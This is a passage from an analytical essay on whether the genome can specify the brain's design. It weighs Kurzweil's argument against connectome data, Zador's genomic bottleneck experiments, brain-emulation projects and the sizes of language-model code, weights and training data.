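Kurzweil's argument from repetition doesn't depend on the genome. A description of repetitive tissue needs only the module, the number of copies and a rule for connecting them. Recording the number takes few bits, only 34 even for the ten billion copies he counted in the cerebellum.

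Kurzweil's count of ten billion repeated modules in the cerebellum is too high. The circuit includes Purkinje cells, large neurons that carry all the output of the cerebellar cortex, and a person has only about 15 to 30 million of them, so a module that contains one can't repeat ten billion times. But reducing the count to 15 million shortens the description by only 10 bits, so the mistake hardly affects his argument.

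The connections matter much more. Kurzweil acknowledged that they contain information but said they are highly repetitive. Novella thought he was dismissing this information, since each copy of the module has its own meaningful pattern of connections to other brain regions and to the body. He conceded that Kurzweil might be right about the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the field of view. But he wrote that nobody knows how a pattern of connections in areas that handle abstract thought represents a word, with its spelling, pronunciation and associated memories.

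That example doesn't count against a short innate design, since people learn words. But Novella and Myers were right that the copies differ. The genome is too small to specify the differences one by one. The 75 to 115 million bytes of DNA whose sequence matters come to 600 to 920 million bits for the entire body. Even if all of them were used for Kurzweil's billion cortical modules, each module would get less than one bit. The differences must therefore come from a general rule (for instance, one that makes a module's connections depend on its position), from chance, or from the input each module receives.

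Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles and formed a map like the one in the visual cortex, though less orderly. The result supports Kurzweil's idea that different parts of the cortex start from much the same circuit. It also supports Novella, because the input changed how that circuit developed.

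### How alike are two brains?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Comparing the connectomes of several animals shows how much of the wiring is the same in each, and therefore how much of it could be inherited.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have long considered its wiring highly predictable. *Inter-individual stereotypy of the Platynereis larval visual connectome* contrasts the worm with flies and mice, in which earlier studies had found considerable variation in the finer connections. A team led by Daniel Witvliet later mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms. According to *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes*, the worms ranged in age from hatching to adulthood. The general layout stayed the same, but the team found enough differences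 in the connections to make each brain partly unique.

Better numbers are available for flies. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compares a complete map of one fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons, with a map of about half of another fly's. The researchers matched the neurons by cell type and checked whether a connection between two types in one map also appeared in the other.

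The other fly had 53% of the connections in the half-brain map. The left and right sides of the complete brain matched only slightly better, at about 60%. The two sides of a brain have the same genome and almost the same experiences, so most of the disagreement probably comes from chance during growth and from errors in the maps. About 65% of the variation in connection strength between the two sides fell within the range that mapping errors alone could produce.

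Weak connections are the least consistent. A connection with a single synapse in the half-brain map had a 42% chance of appearing on a given side of the other brain. Connections with more than ten synapses reappeared over 90% of the time. These stronger connections made up only 16% of the total but contained about 79% of the synapses.

The maps also show that development tolerates accidents. On the left side of the complete brain, a bundle of fibres takes an unusual route around another structure but still reaches the correct targets. The complete brain has about 2,600 Kenyon cells on each side, which the fly needs for memory, while the half-brain has 1,917. These cells receive information about smells through largely random connections. The genome apparently specifies the type of cell and its approximate number, chance determines much of the wiring, and the fly learns what the resulting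 signals mean.

So a fly reliably inherits something closer to a plan of which cell types connect strongly than to a full wiring diagram. Such a plan can be short. The comparison covered 572,980 connections among about 3,600 cell types, and the strong 16% come to about 92,000. Naming the receiving cell type takes 12 bits, so a list of the strong connections takes 1.1 million bits, or less than 140,000 bytes. The list covers only about half of the connections in the central part of the brain, and it leaves out the shapes and positions of the cells. But the fly's genome holds about 45 million bytes at two bits a letter, enough for a list hundreds of times as long.

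There is less evidence of this kind for mammals. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) mapped about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain, containing more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Before removing the tissue, they recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. For a companion paper, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, the researchers trained an artificial network to predict how the recorded neurons would respond to any video, and used it to work out what each neuron responds to. Their main finding was that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other, in different layers of the cortex and in several visual areas.

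Kurzweil's argument from repetition requires a wiring rule that applies across the cortex, but the mouse map doesn't show that the rule is innate. The mouse was about eleven weeks old and had been able to see for about two months. Synapses between neurons that are active together tend to strengthen, so experience could have produced the pattern, or at least sharpened it. The map also covers only one mouse, so it doesn't show how much of the wiring another mouse would share.

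A mouse's genome is too small to list every connection in even this small piece of brain. Identifying one of 200,000 cells takes about 18 bits, so identifying the target of each of the half billion synapses takes about 9 billion bits. The mouse's entire genome holds about 5.4 billion.

### Too many synapses to list

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, does the same calculation for a human brain. Anthony Zador is a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. He assumes 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 100 trillion synapses in all. (This is less than half of Ganapati's figure for the cortex alone, but estimates vary and the conclusion is the same with either.) Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes

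log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits

so naming the target of every synapse takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has 6 × 10⁹. Zador says that it falls short by at least six orders of magnitude, though his figures make it slightly less, a factor of about 620,000.

Other ways of counting lead to the same conclusion. *Lost in translation* uses a more conservative estimate of one bit per synapse. One could also assume, since many connections are local, that each neuron connects only to the nearest 10,000 neurons. Identifying the target would then take about 13 bits per synapse.

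| What the list records | Bits | Multiple of the genome's 6 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per synapse | 100 trillion | 17,000 |
| Each target, out of 10,000 nearby neurons | 1.3 quadrillion | 220,000 |
| Each target, out of 100 billion neurons | 3.7 quadrillion | 620,000 |

The worm's genome, by contrast, is large enough to contain a complete wiring diagram. The worm has about 7,000 synapses, and identifying one of its 302 neurons takes a little over 8 bits, so a full list would take about 58,000 bits. The genome holds about 200 million bits. But the differences between Witvliet's worms suggest that development wouldn't follow such a diagram exactly.

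The human genome can't list the brain's connections, so it has to give rules for making them, leave much of the wiring to learning and chance, or do both. *Lost in translation* goes further and concludes that a great deal of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. The numbers alone don't prove this. Zador gives the example of a one-sentence rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which produces exactly the same grid every time, however many billions of neurons there are. Brains do vary, but we know that from comparing them, and the genome would be too small to list the synapses even if every brain were identical.

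### Zador's genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the way innate wiring is squeezed into a much smaller genome the "genomic bottleneck". He starts from almost the same numbers as Kurzweil, but Kurzweil wanted to show how little information the innate design contains, while Zador is impressed by how much behaviour animals get from it.

He argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by the other species still digs like its biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see any. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds that newly hatched turtles head for the sea and that human fetuses recognise face-like objects in the womb.

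Zador also has an evolutionary explanation. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, and a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If their adult abilities are equal, the first species should outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the first month and they can breed sooner. Learning is more useful where the environment changes too fast for evolution to keep up. For example, an animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

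In his view, the innate part often serves as scaffolding for what the animal learns. Rats have place cells, neurons that each become active in a particular location. A young rat's place cells form a map the first time it explores outside the nest, so the ability is innate, but the map depends on where the rat is. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* cites a 2005 study of epileptic patients with electrodes in their brains, in which researchers found a neuron that seemed to respond only to the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient saw her picture or her written name. The response to Halle Berry has to be learned, but neurons of this kind don't occur all over the brain, so the post infers that the region where they do occur has some special inherited structure for learning about people and objects.

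This is good evidence against the view that a brain without experience has hardly any design. It is weaker for humans than for spiders, and Zador calls humans an outlier that may spend more time learning than any other animal. His examples also don't show how many bytes it takes to specify a behaviour, since the difference between two species' burrows could depend on a handful of genes that adjust an ability both share.

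Zador suggests that the genome's small size may be an advantage, because it favours general wiring rules that work in many situations. He argues that the genome could have been larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size of ours. But most of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeats with no known function, so its size doesn't show that a genome could hold 40 times as many useful instructions. Mutation probably sets a stricter limit, because each generation inherits more harmful errors when more of the DNA letters matter.

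### A small network that wires a large one

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial neural networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The researchers used a small network, representing the genome, to generate the weights of a large one, representing the brain. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits, a little like the molecules that growing nerve fibres recognise on other cells. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them.

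For a network that reads handwritten digits, the procedure was:

1. Give the large network random weights and train it briefly, on 10,000 images.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights as closely as it can.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the ones that the small network generates.
4. Train the large network briefly again, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

The researchers then tested the large network on new images, using only the weights from the small network. Random guessing would get 10% of these right.

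| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct before further learning | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The small network behind the 94% result has only 1,973 numbers. When the researchers shuffled the weights it had generated, the large network did no better than guessing, so the small network was supplying a useful arrangement of weights as well as a suitable mix of sizes. This compression is lossy because the original weights can't be recovered. Shuvaev and colleagues judged it by how well the large network performed.

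In the video game BeamRider, a network whose 3.3 million weights had been compressed about 3,500-fold started out playing almost as well as a fully trained one. The researchers also trained a simulated two-legged cheetah to run. With ordinary training, it often learned to move by tumbling on its head or sliding along on its back. With weights from the small network, compressed only 4.9-fold, it ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers made gravity 50% stronger, this cheetah did badly at first but adapted faster than one that started with ordinary trained weights, which had to unlearn its odd habits.

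The bottleneck helped less in other respects than its inventors had hoped. A network that started with generated weights performed better at first but learned no faster than any other. Weights from the digit task were a slightly worse starting point than random ones for recognising clothes. Weights from the photograph task helped with reading house numbers as much as the uncompressed weights did. The benefit came mainly from the early layers, which detect simple features.

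The experiments also differ from biology because what the large network learns in each cycle goes straight into the small network, as if children inherited their parents' lessons. Shuvaev and colleagues call this biologically unrealistic, though they expect natural selection to have a similar effect in the long run. Only the last generation has an innate ability to read digits, and that ability came from the training images, much as a spider's hunting skill may reflect the successes and failures of earlier spiders. Information about the environment can therefore reach an animal through its genome as well as its senses, and Kurzweil's byte count already includes the part that arrives through the genome.

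The compression is also far smaller than a brain would need. To fit in the DNA that matters, at most 115 million bytes, the full list of connections in a human brain would have to be compressed about 4 million-fold. The highest compression in these experiments was about a thousandth of that. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method should suit large networks, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. This ensures that every neuron can have its own label, but not that a small network can generate useful weights for billions of neurons. The experiments used networks of a few million weights at most.

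Later work has moved a little closer to real brains. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the compressed code gives a range of likely values for each weight and the computer picks one at random, so two networks with the same "genome" differ slightly. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to networks whose neurons feed back into one another. Networks with generated weights did as well as directly trained ones on two tasks, and their weights were much more compressible. Within the modules of the directly trained networks, the weights for the easier task were harder to compress than those for the more difficult one. At least in these networks, complicated wiring came partly from the training method, so it was a poor guide to how complicated a solution the task required.

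## Does a short description make the brain quick to understand?

Kurzweil's prediction that the brain would be understood within two decades does not follow from his estimate that its design can be described in 25 million bytes. The length of the description may limit how much there is to learn about the design, but predicting a date also requires knowing how much people have already learned and how fast they are learning. Kurzweil based the speed on a separate premise, that knowledge of the brain grows exponentially.

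Kurzweil did not rely on the genome when he argued in an earlier talk, Edge's *The Singularity*, that the brain could be understood quickly. He granted that fast computers would be useless without the right software, but said that "our knowledge of how the brain works is also growing exponentially". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) already expected results within a couple of decades and made the size of the genome a separate point.

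### Seven doublings

In his August 2010 reply to Myers, Kurzweil defended the premise with the example of the Human Genome Project. He wrote that halfway through the fifteen-year project, critics complained that it had identified only 1% of the genome. But its capacity was doubling every year, he argued, so it needed only seven more doublings to get from 1% to 100%, and it was finished seven years later.

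Kurzweil's account of the history is roughly accurate. The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 and ended in April 2003, two years ahead of plan. Large-scale sequencing of human DNA was only starting in the spring of 1996, seven years before the end, so his figure of 1% is about right, though that was a little before the halfway mark. The critics were also wrong to expect more by then, because the plan reserved the early years for making rough maps of the chromosomes and developing better machines, and left most of the sequencing until later.

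The claim that the sequenced share of the genome doubled every year is less accurate. Laboratories had finished only a few percent of the genome by 1998 and had a rough draft of about 90% by the middle of 2000, which is about four doublings in two years. New sequencing machines, extra money and competition from a private company, Celera, had all come at about the same time.

Kurzweil's calculation works for the genome because scientists knew the total, three billion letters, and could count how many they had sequenced. In 2010 nobody could say what share of the brain's workings scientists understood. To show how much this matters, the table gives the year in which understanding would be complete if it grew exponentially from 2010.

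| Share of the brain that scientists understood in 2010 | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2013 | 2017 | 2027 |
| A hundredth | 2017 | 2023 | 2043 |
| A thousandth | 2020 | 2030 | 2060 |
| A millionth | 2030 | 2050 | 2110 |

Kurzweil's date is right if scientists understood a millionth of the brain and doubled that fraction every year, or a thousandth and doubled it every two years. He gave no reason to prefer either of these assumptions to those behind the other ten dates. Myers made the same complaint when he asked, "Why not say 5 years? Why not 50?" He added that a penny in the bank today won't be a million dollars in twenty years. At 5% interest, the penny grows exponentially but will be worth less than three cents by then. It would have to double every nine months to reach a million dollars.

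Kurzweil also changed his forecast. Before the August talk, he had described the goal as "fully modeling and simulating" the brain. In his reply to Myers, the goal was to understand the brain's "basic principles of operation". This is a much smaller goal, just as understanding why aeroplanes stay up is a smaller goal than modelling a particular airliner. Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, called the narrower goal so vague that Kurzweil could declare victory at any point, and added that one could argue scientists had already reached it.

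### The complexity brake

The genome example also depends on the work not getting harder as it goes on. Novella thought the last tenth of sequencing was as difficult as the first, but that understanding the brain gets harder because each discovery exposes more complexity. He imagined a technology in which every 1% improvement is ten times as hard as the one before. If tools double in power every year, they take 3.3 years to become ten times as powerful, so the technology would improve by a steady 1% every 3.3 years even though the tools improved exponentially.

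Novella was too generous to Kurzweil about sequencing. The last 8% of the human genome consists largely of long repeats, which were much harder to piece together, and researchers didn't finish it until 2022, nineteen years after the Human Genome Project officially ended. Novella was also wrong to use speech recognition as his example of a technology with diminishing returns. Within a few years neural networks had greatly improved it, and in 2016 Microsoft researchers reported a program that transcribed telephone conversations about as accurately as professionals. Novella's warning that nobody can predict the roadblocks and breakthroughs in any one technology applies to sceptical forecasts too.

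In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also founded a brain research institute, published a similar objection in *MIT Technology Review* with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They called it the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main claim, that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

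Allen and Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast of superhuman AI by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045 because it would take a massive acceleration of science, and they didn't expect duplication to avoid the problem. Their article, also covered in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, compares the brain to a bird. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

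In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained on 19 October that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he paraphrased. He answered the complexity brake by saying that engineers designing an artificial pancreas work out what one insulin-producing cell does and apply that to all the others, without modeling every part of every cell. He also returned to the genome, arguing that if every circuit in the brain were unique, the design would need far more information than the genome holds.

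Allen and Greaves's complexity brake only requires the work to be slow, and the size of the genome doesn't determine how long it takes to work out what a circuit does. It would refute a stronger claim, that there will always be more design to discover. The pancreas is also an easy case, because physiologists knew that its insulin-producing cells help control blood sugar, and engineers can check their device with a glucose meter. Nobody can say as clearly what most of the cortex does, so there is nothing similar to check a model against.

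In *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson quoted another part of the answer, in which Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a brain "bottom up" without understanding it. Kurzweil wanted researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how the modules connect, and then to use the methods they find in AI. Hanson found this consistent with Kurzweil's optimism, since someone who expects to understand the brain soon has little need to copy it blindly. Hanson himself expected a "long slow road" to understanding how the brain is organised, so he thought copying a brain without understanding it was more likely, although Allen and Greaves had argued against that too.

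### Short but hard to read

A limit on a program's length gives almost no help in finding the program. Jordan thought a program with the brain's abilities would fit in 50 million bytes, or 400 million bits. At the end of *Complexity of Intelligence*, he joked that he now only had to pick the right one out of 2^(400 million), a number with about 120 million digits. Neuroscientists don't have to search blindly, but that is because they have working brains to study.

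Even people who have a short program may not understand it. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. If it has two symbols and five internal states, the table has ten entries and fits in six bytes. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a machine of a given size can run on a blank tape before it stops. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online group, mostly of amateurs, proved that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. For some six-state machines, whose tables fit in seven bytes, nobody knows whether they ever stop.

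A 2025 essay on LessWrong uses the kidney to argue that a tightly compressed design may be harder to read than a longer one. Programmers make code readable by keeping separate jobs in separate places and adding names and comments. Code without these features is shorter but much harder to follow. Natural selection never favoured a readable genome. The same genes do different jobs all over the body. For example, Notch helps decide which cells become neurons and also helps the kidney form its filtering units. Non-functional DNA also makes the genome harder to read, because biologists first have to find the parts that matter.

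People learned how kidneys filter blood by studying kidneys, and nobody could have worked it out from the DNA alone. Engineers built dialysis machines in the 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. This is partly encouraging for Kurzweil, because they reproduced the kidney's main function without reading the genetic instructions for building one. But they could do this because they knew what the machine had to remove from the blood.

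### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* is a good test of how much a short description helps, because a list of its synapses fits in a little over 7,000 bytes. John White and his colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand through printed microscope images. Forty years later, nobody has used the diagram to build a convincing computer simulation of the worm.

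*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to simulate the worm. OpenWorm, which started in 2011, modelled it from the channels in its cell membranes up to a crawling body. Signals went from the simulated neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm could not sense what its body was doing. BAAIWorm (2024) added this feedback. It has 96 muscles and zigzags towards a chemical source, but it includes only 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons. The real animal also looks for its preferred temperature, sleeps, and learns which smells mean food.

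The wiring diagram isn't enough because it shows where neurons connect but leaves out both how each neuron responds to its inputs and any signals that travel outside the synapses. Biologists have found 461 pairings of a neuropeptide (a small signalling molecule) with a receptor that detects it. In one experiment, researchers activated neurons with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't go where researchers would expect from the wiring diagram. One scientist told MIT's McGovern Institute that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

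Other researchers leave out the biology and train artificial networks on recordings of worm neurons. With data from 284 worms, these networks could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from 8,400 worms.

This record is good evidence for the complexity brake, since biologists had the worm's complete wiring diagram decades before they learned how much signalling it leaves out. But few people have worked on the problem. OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Research on the worm might have gone faster with thousands of people and billions of dollars.

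### Rats, flies and a billion euros

Markram had far more money. He had promised a human brain within ten years, a deadline that passed in 2019 without one. (Jordan thought the ten-year date in the press had been Markram's all along.) In 2015 the Blue Brain Project published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, mentions a later model of 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of a rat's brain. Nobody had mapped the rat's wiring, so these models had to rely on assumptions about which neurons connect.

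The EU's Human Brain Project, which Markram at first led, took up related goals in 2013, with roughly €1 billion for a decade. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management. The project then shifted away from simulating a whole human brain and towards brain atlases, software and shared computing, and it ended in 2023 without such a simulation. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data and writes that several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected", but this understates the shortfall, since Blue Brain missed its main goal.

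Work on the fly has gone better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues used the new map of the fly's brain to model more than 127,000 of its neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The model's results matched what biologists already knew about the circuits for feeding and grooming. One rule for every neuron was enough to get these results, which gives some support to Kurzweil's view that the brain uses simple elements many times. But the researchers still needed the map, and the model leaves out learning and most chemical signalling. A separate project has built a virtual fly body that walks and grooms, but engineers wrote much of its control system, and Schons says its connection to simulated neurons is only planned.

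Computing power isn't the main obstacle, even for a human brain. Researchers have run a simplified model with as many neurons as a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, 120 times slower than real time. The run was a test of the computers, because nobody has the wiring of a human brain to put into the model. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

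These projects provide some of the measurements that Myers said were missing. The inflation-adjusted cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, halving about every five years. The rate at which researchers can record data from living neurons has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. Both trends are exponential, as Kurzweil predicted, but slower than the yearly doubling in his genome example. They also measure only data collection, and researchers' understanding of the worm has lagged far behind the data.

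At $100 a neuron, a map of a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons expects better software to make human proofreading, the largest expense, 50 to 100 times cheaper in the coming years. Recording the neurons' activity is harder. On current trends, he thinks recording every neuron in a living mouse's brain is decades away, and that doing the same for a human may take centuries or never happen. He hopes software can learn to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, but he calls this "speculative and unproven".

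His optimistic forecast is a faithful model of a mouse's brain in the mid-2030s and a human's in the late 2040s. His conservative forecast adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen co-founded, published a similar assessment, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. It puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away" and a fly or zebrafish three to eight years away. The article is about the 2025 report, which one of the institute's researchers co-wrote, so the two assessments are not independent. But both come from people who want the project to succeed, and sixteen years after Kurzweil's forecast they still expect to need at least another two decades.

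### What would count in 2030

Kurzweil's two decades end in August 2030. If the goal is to simulate the whole brain, success would mean a model that includes nearly all of a human brain's neurons, uses wiring from a real brain, and responds as a person would in situations its builders didn't use to adjust it. The threshold for "nearly all" is debatable. Zanichelli and colleagues require 90% of the neurons, while the web edition of their report, *Research Report* (2025), requires 95%, but the difference won't matter in 2030. The US National Institutes of Health launched a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse's brain by 2028. Unless AI speeds up neuroscience far more than it has so far, this version of the forecast will fail by a wide margin.

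Unless the "basic principles of operation" are defined more strictly, the forecast can't be proved wrong. A reasonable test would be whether neuroscientists can explain how a region of the cortex computes and learns, predict how its neurons will respond to something new, and build a system on the same principles that does the same job. They would have to do this for a region that handles language or planning as well as for the primary visual cortex, which Novella called the "lowest hanging fruit". An AI system that matches human abilities wouldn't count unless neuroscientists could also show that its principles operate in the brain.

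As of late 2026, neuroscientists have good partial accounts of early vision and of how some synapses change with activity, but no agreed account of what the cortex as a whole computes. A breakthrough in the next four years is possible, especially if Kurzweil is right that one repeated circuit performs most of the cortex's computation. He will have missed the easier goal too if neuroscientists still disagree in 2030 about how that circuit works.

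## How much specification do today's AI systems need?

A large language model is an AI system that learns from text to write, answer questions and program. The code that trains one can be far shorter than Kurzweil's million lines, but the trained model is many times larger than the human genome, and its training data is far larger than the model. Whether these sizes support Kurzweil depends on which of them corresponds to the genome.

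In spring 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that one of the best, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and possibly longer ones.

### Code, weights and data

People write the training code but not the model's weights, which start out as random numbers. In the first stage, called pretraining, the code feeds text into the model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of one). The code then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely, and repeats this for trillions of tokens. In shorter stages afterwards, the model learns from selected data to solve problems and follow instructions.

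Olmo 3 is a good model to measure because its developers published its weights, data and code. The Allen Institute for AI, another of Paul Allen's foundations, released it in late 2025. The smaller version has about 7 billion weights, which take up about 14 billion bytes in a common format that uses two bytes per weight. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's pretraining data at 5.93 trillion tokens, or 23.7 trillion bytes, and the data for the later stages at another 780 billion bytes.

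The clearest figures for the code come from *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), which shows the whole process of making a chatbot. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, deliberately kept it small enough for one person to read. It has 8,304 lines in 44 files, or 333,989 characters. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *nanochat* and published the month the program came out, October 2025, gives about 8,000 lines. A version of the model that costs $800 to train has 1.9 billion weights and learned from 38 billion tokens, or about 180 billion characters.

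| Size in bytes | nanochat, $800 version | Olmo 3, smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | 334,000 | 10 million (a guess) |
| Weights, at two bytes each | 3.8 billion | 14 billion |
| Training data | 180 billion | 24.5 trillion |

The guess for Olmo's code is thirty times the size of nanochat, to allow for software that spreads the work over many more processors. Even if the code is ten times larger than that, it is less than 1% of the size of the weights.

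Kurzweil's million lines corresponded to 25 million bytes. nanochat has less than a hundredth as many lines and about a seventy-fifth as many bytes, but its models are weak. A $100 version solved under 8% of a standard set of school maths problems, and Karpathy says talking to it is like talking to a kindergartener. The $800 version outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but Karpathy says it falls far short of GPT-5. So nanochat shows how short the code for a working language model can be, though the best models may need more.

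### The libraries underneath

nanochat also relies on a good deal of code that its line count leaves out. It runs on PyTorch, a library of tools for building neural networks, which has more than a million lines of its own. Counting PyTorch would put nanochat past Kurzweil's figure. Vergara-Browne and colleagues face the same choice when they measure program length, and they treat the Python language and all its libraries as part of the machine. This is the interpreter problem again, with PyTorch in the place of the cell.

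In February 2026 Karpathy published a 200-line program that trains and runs a small language model without any libraries. It includes the network, the method for working out how each weight affects the error, and the loop that adjusts the weights. Karpathy writes in *microgpt* that these lines contain the full algorithm and that "Everything else is just efficiency." Most of the million lines in PyTorch, which nanochat uses, therefore make training faster or do jobs that a language model doesn't need.

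Plain Python is far less efficient, though. Training the $100 version of nanochat takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which eight graphics processors complete in four hours. At ten million operations a second, an optimistic speed for plain Python, the same training would take more than 100,000 years. Karpathy's short program can invent plausible names but can't hold a conversation. It learns only from a list of 32,000 names, and according to *Karpathy's MicroGPT* it has 27 tokens, the letters of the alphabet and a marker.

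Production systems need much more code because they have to be fast and reliable on many kinds of hardware. FP8 training, for example, is faster because it stores some numbers in 8 bits. Wang (2026) counts about 150 lines of code for this feature in a later version of nanochat and about 2,000 in torchao, a standard library. If the same ratio held for the whole program, 8,304 lines would become about 110,000, still far fewer than a million. But one feature is weak evidence about a whole system, and the companies with the strongest models don't publish their code.

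### Which part corresponds to the genome?

If the genome corresponds to the training code, then an adult's synapses correspond to the weights and a lifetime of experience to the data. On this comparison, a short specification and a lot of learning are enough for intelligence, as Kurzweil held. The DNA whose sequence matters, 75 to 115 million bytes, is more than 200 times the size of nanochat, so it has room for a learning algorithm and much else. The comparison also fits because a person's genome stays nearly constant while the synapses change, just as the training code stays constant while the weights change.

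The main difficulty is that people learn from far less data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that reading this much would take about a hundred lifetimes of about 32 years each, with no breaks for sleep. At the same rate, reading Olmo 3's pretraining data would take about 2,000 lifetimes. The genome must therefore supply something that the training code lacks. This might be a better learning algorithm, or knowledge about the world that a language model has to get from text.

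If the genome holds mostly knowledge, it looks more like a set of pretrained weights. In that case, evolution did the training over hundreds of millions of years, and what an animal learns in its lifetime is a small adjustment. This is close to Zador's view of innate behaviour.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how small the adjustment can be for a language model. They defined the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then asked how long that program must be if it can use a pretrained model's weights without counting them toward its length. Since nobody can be certain of finding the shortest program, they built many and kept the shortest that reached the score. The programs contained compressed examples for further training, a few extra weights, or only a prompt, which is text placed before the question.

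The programs were often tiny. One of 545 bytes raised the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, to 72% on school maths problems. None of the pretrained models had scored above 30% on these without help. Another, of 499 bytes, greatly improved the smaller model's translations from English to French. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues started from random weights, they got the smaller model to at most 1.1% in maths, compared with 67.6% from the pretrained weights. Later training stages made the best scores even easier to reach. But for another model, SmolLM3, the maths score kept improving until the program reached about 6 billion bytes, so pretraining doesn't always leave only a small adjustment to make.

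The comparison with weights fits humans poorly. A child who learns 20,000 words has learned much more than 500 bytes, and by adulthood learning has changed a vast number of synapses. The sizes don't match either, since Olmo's 14 billion bytes of weights are almost nineteen times the size of the uncompressed human genome. The DNA whose sequence matters could hold at most 58 million weights at two bytes each, about a thirtieth of the number in nanochat's $800 version. The genome can't be a plain list of weights for a capable network, though it could generate some of them, as the small networks did in the genomic bottleneck experiments.

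For humans, then, the training code is the better match, provided that it includes some innate preferences and abilities as well as a learning algorithm. The formula for the genome bound also applies to language models, so the finished weights hold no more information than the code, data and random numbers used in training combined. Olmo's data is 1,750 times the size of its weights, so the data can easily supply what the code does not. Measuring only the code and concluding that the finished model must be simple would be the mistake Myers accused Kurzweil of making. Kurzweil avoided it by limiting his claim to the brain before it learns.

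### Cotra's genome anchor

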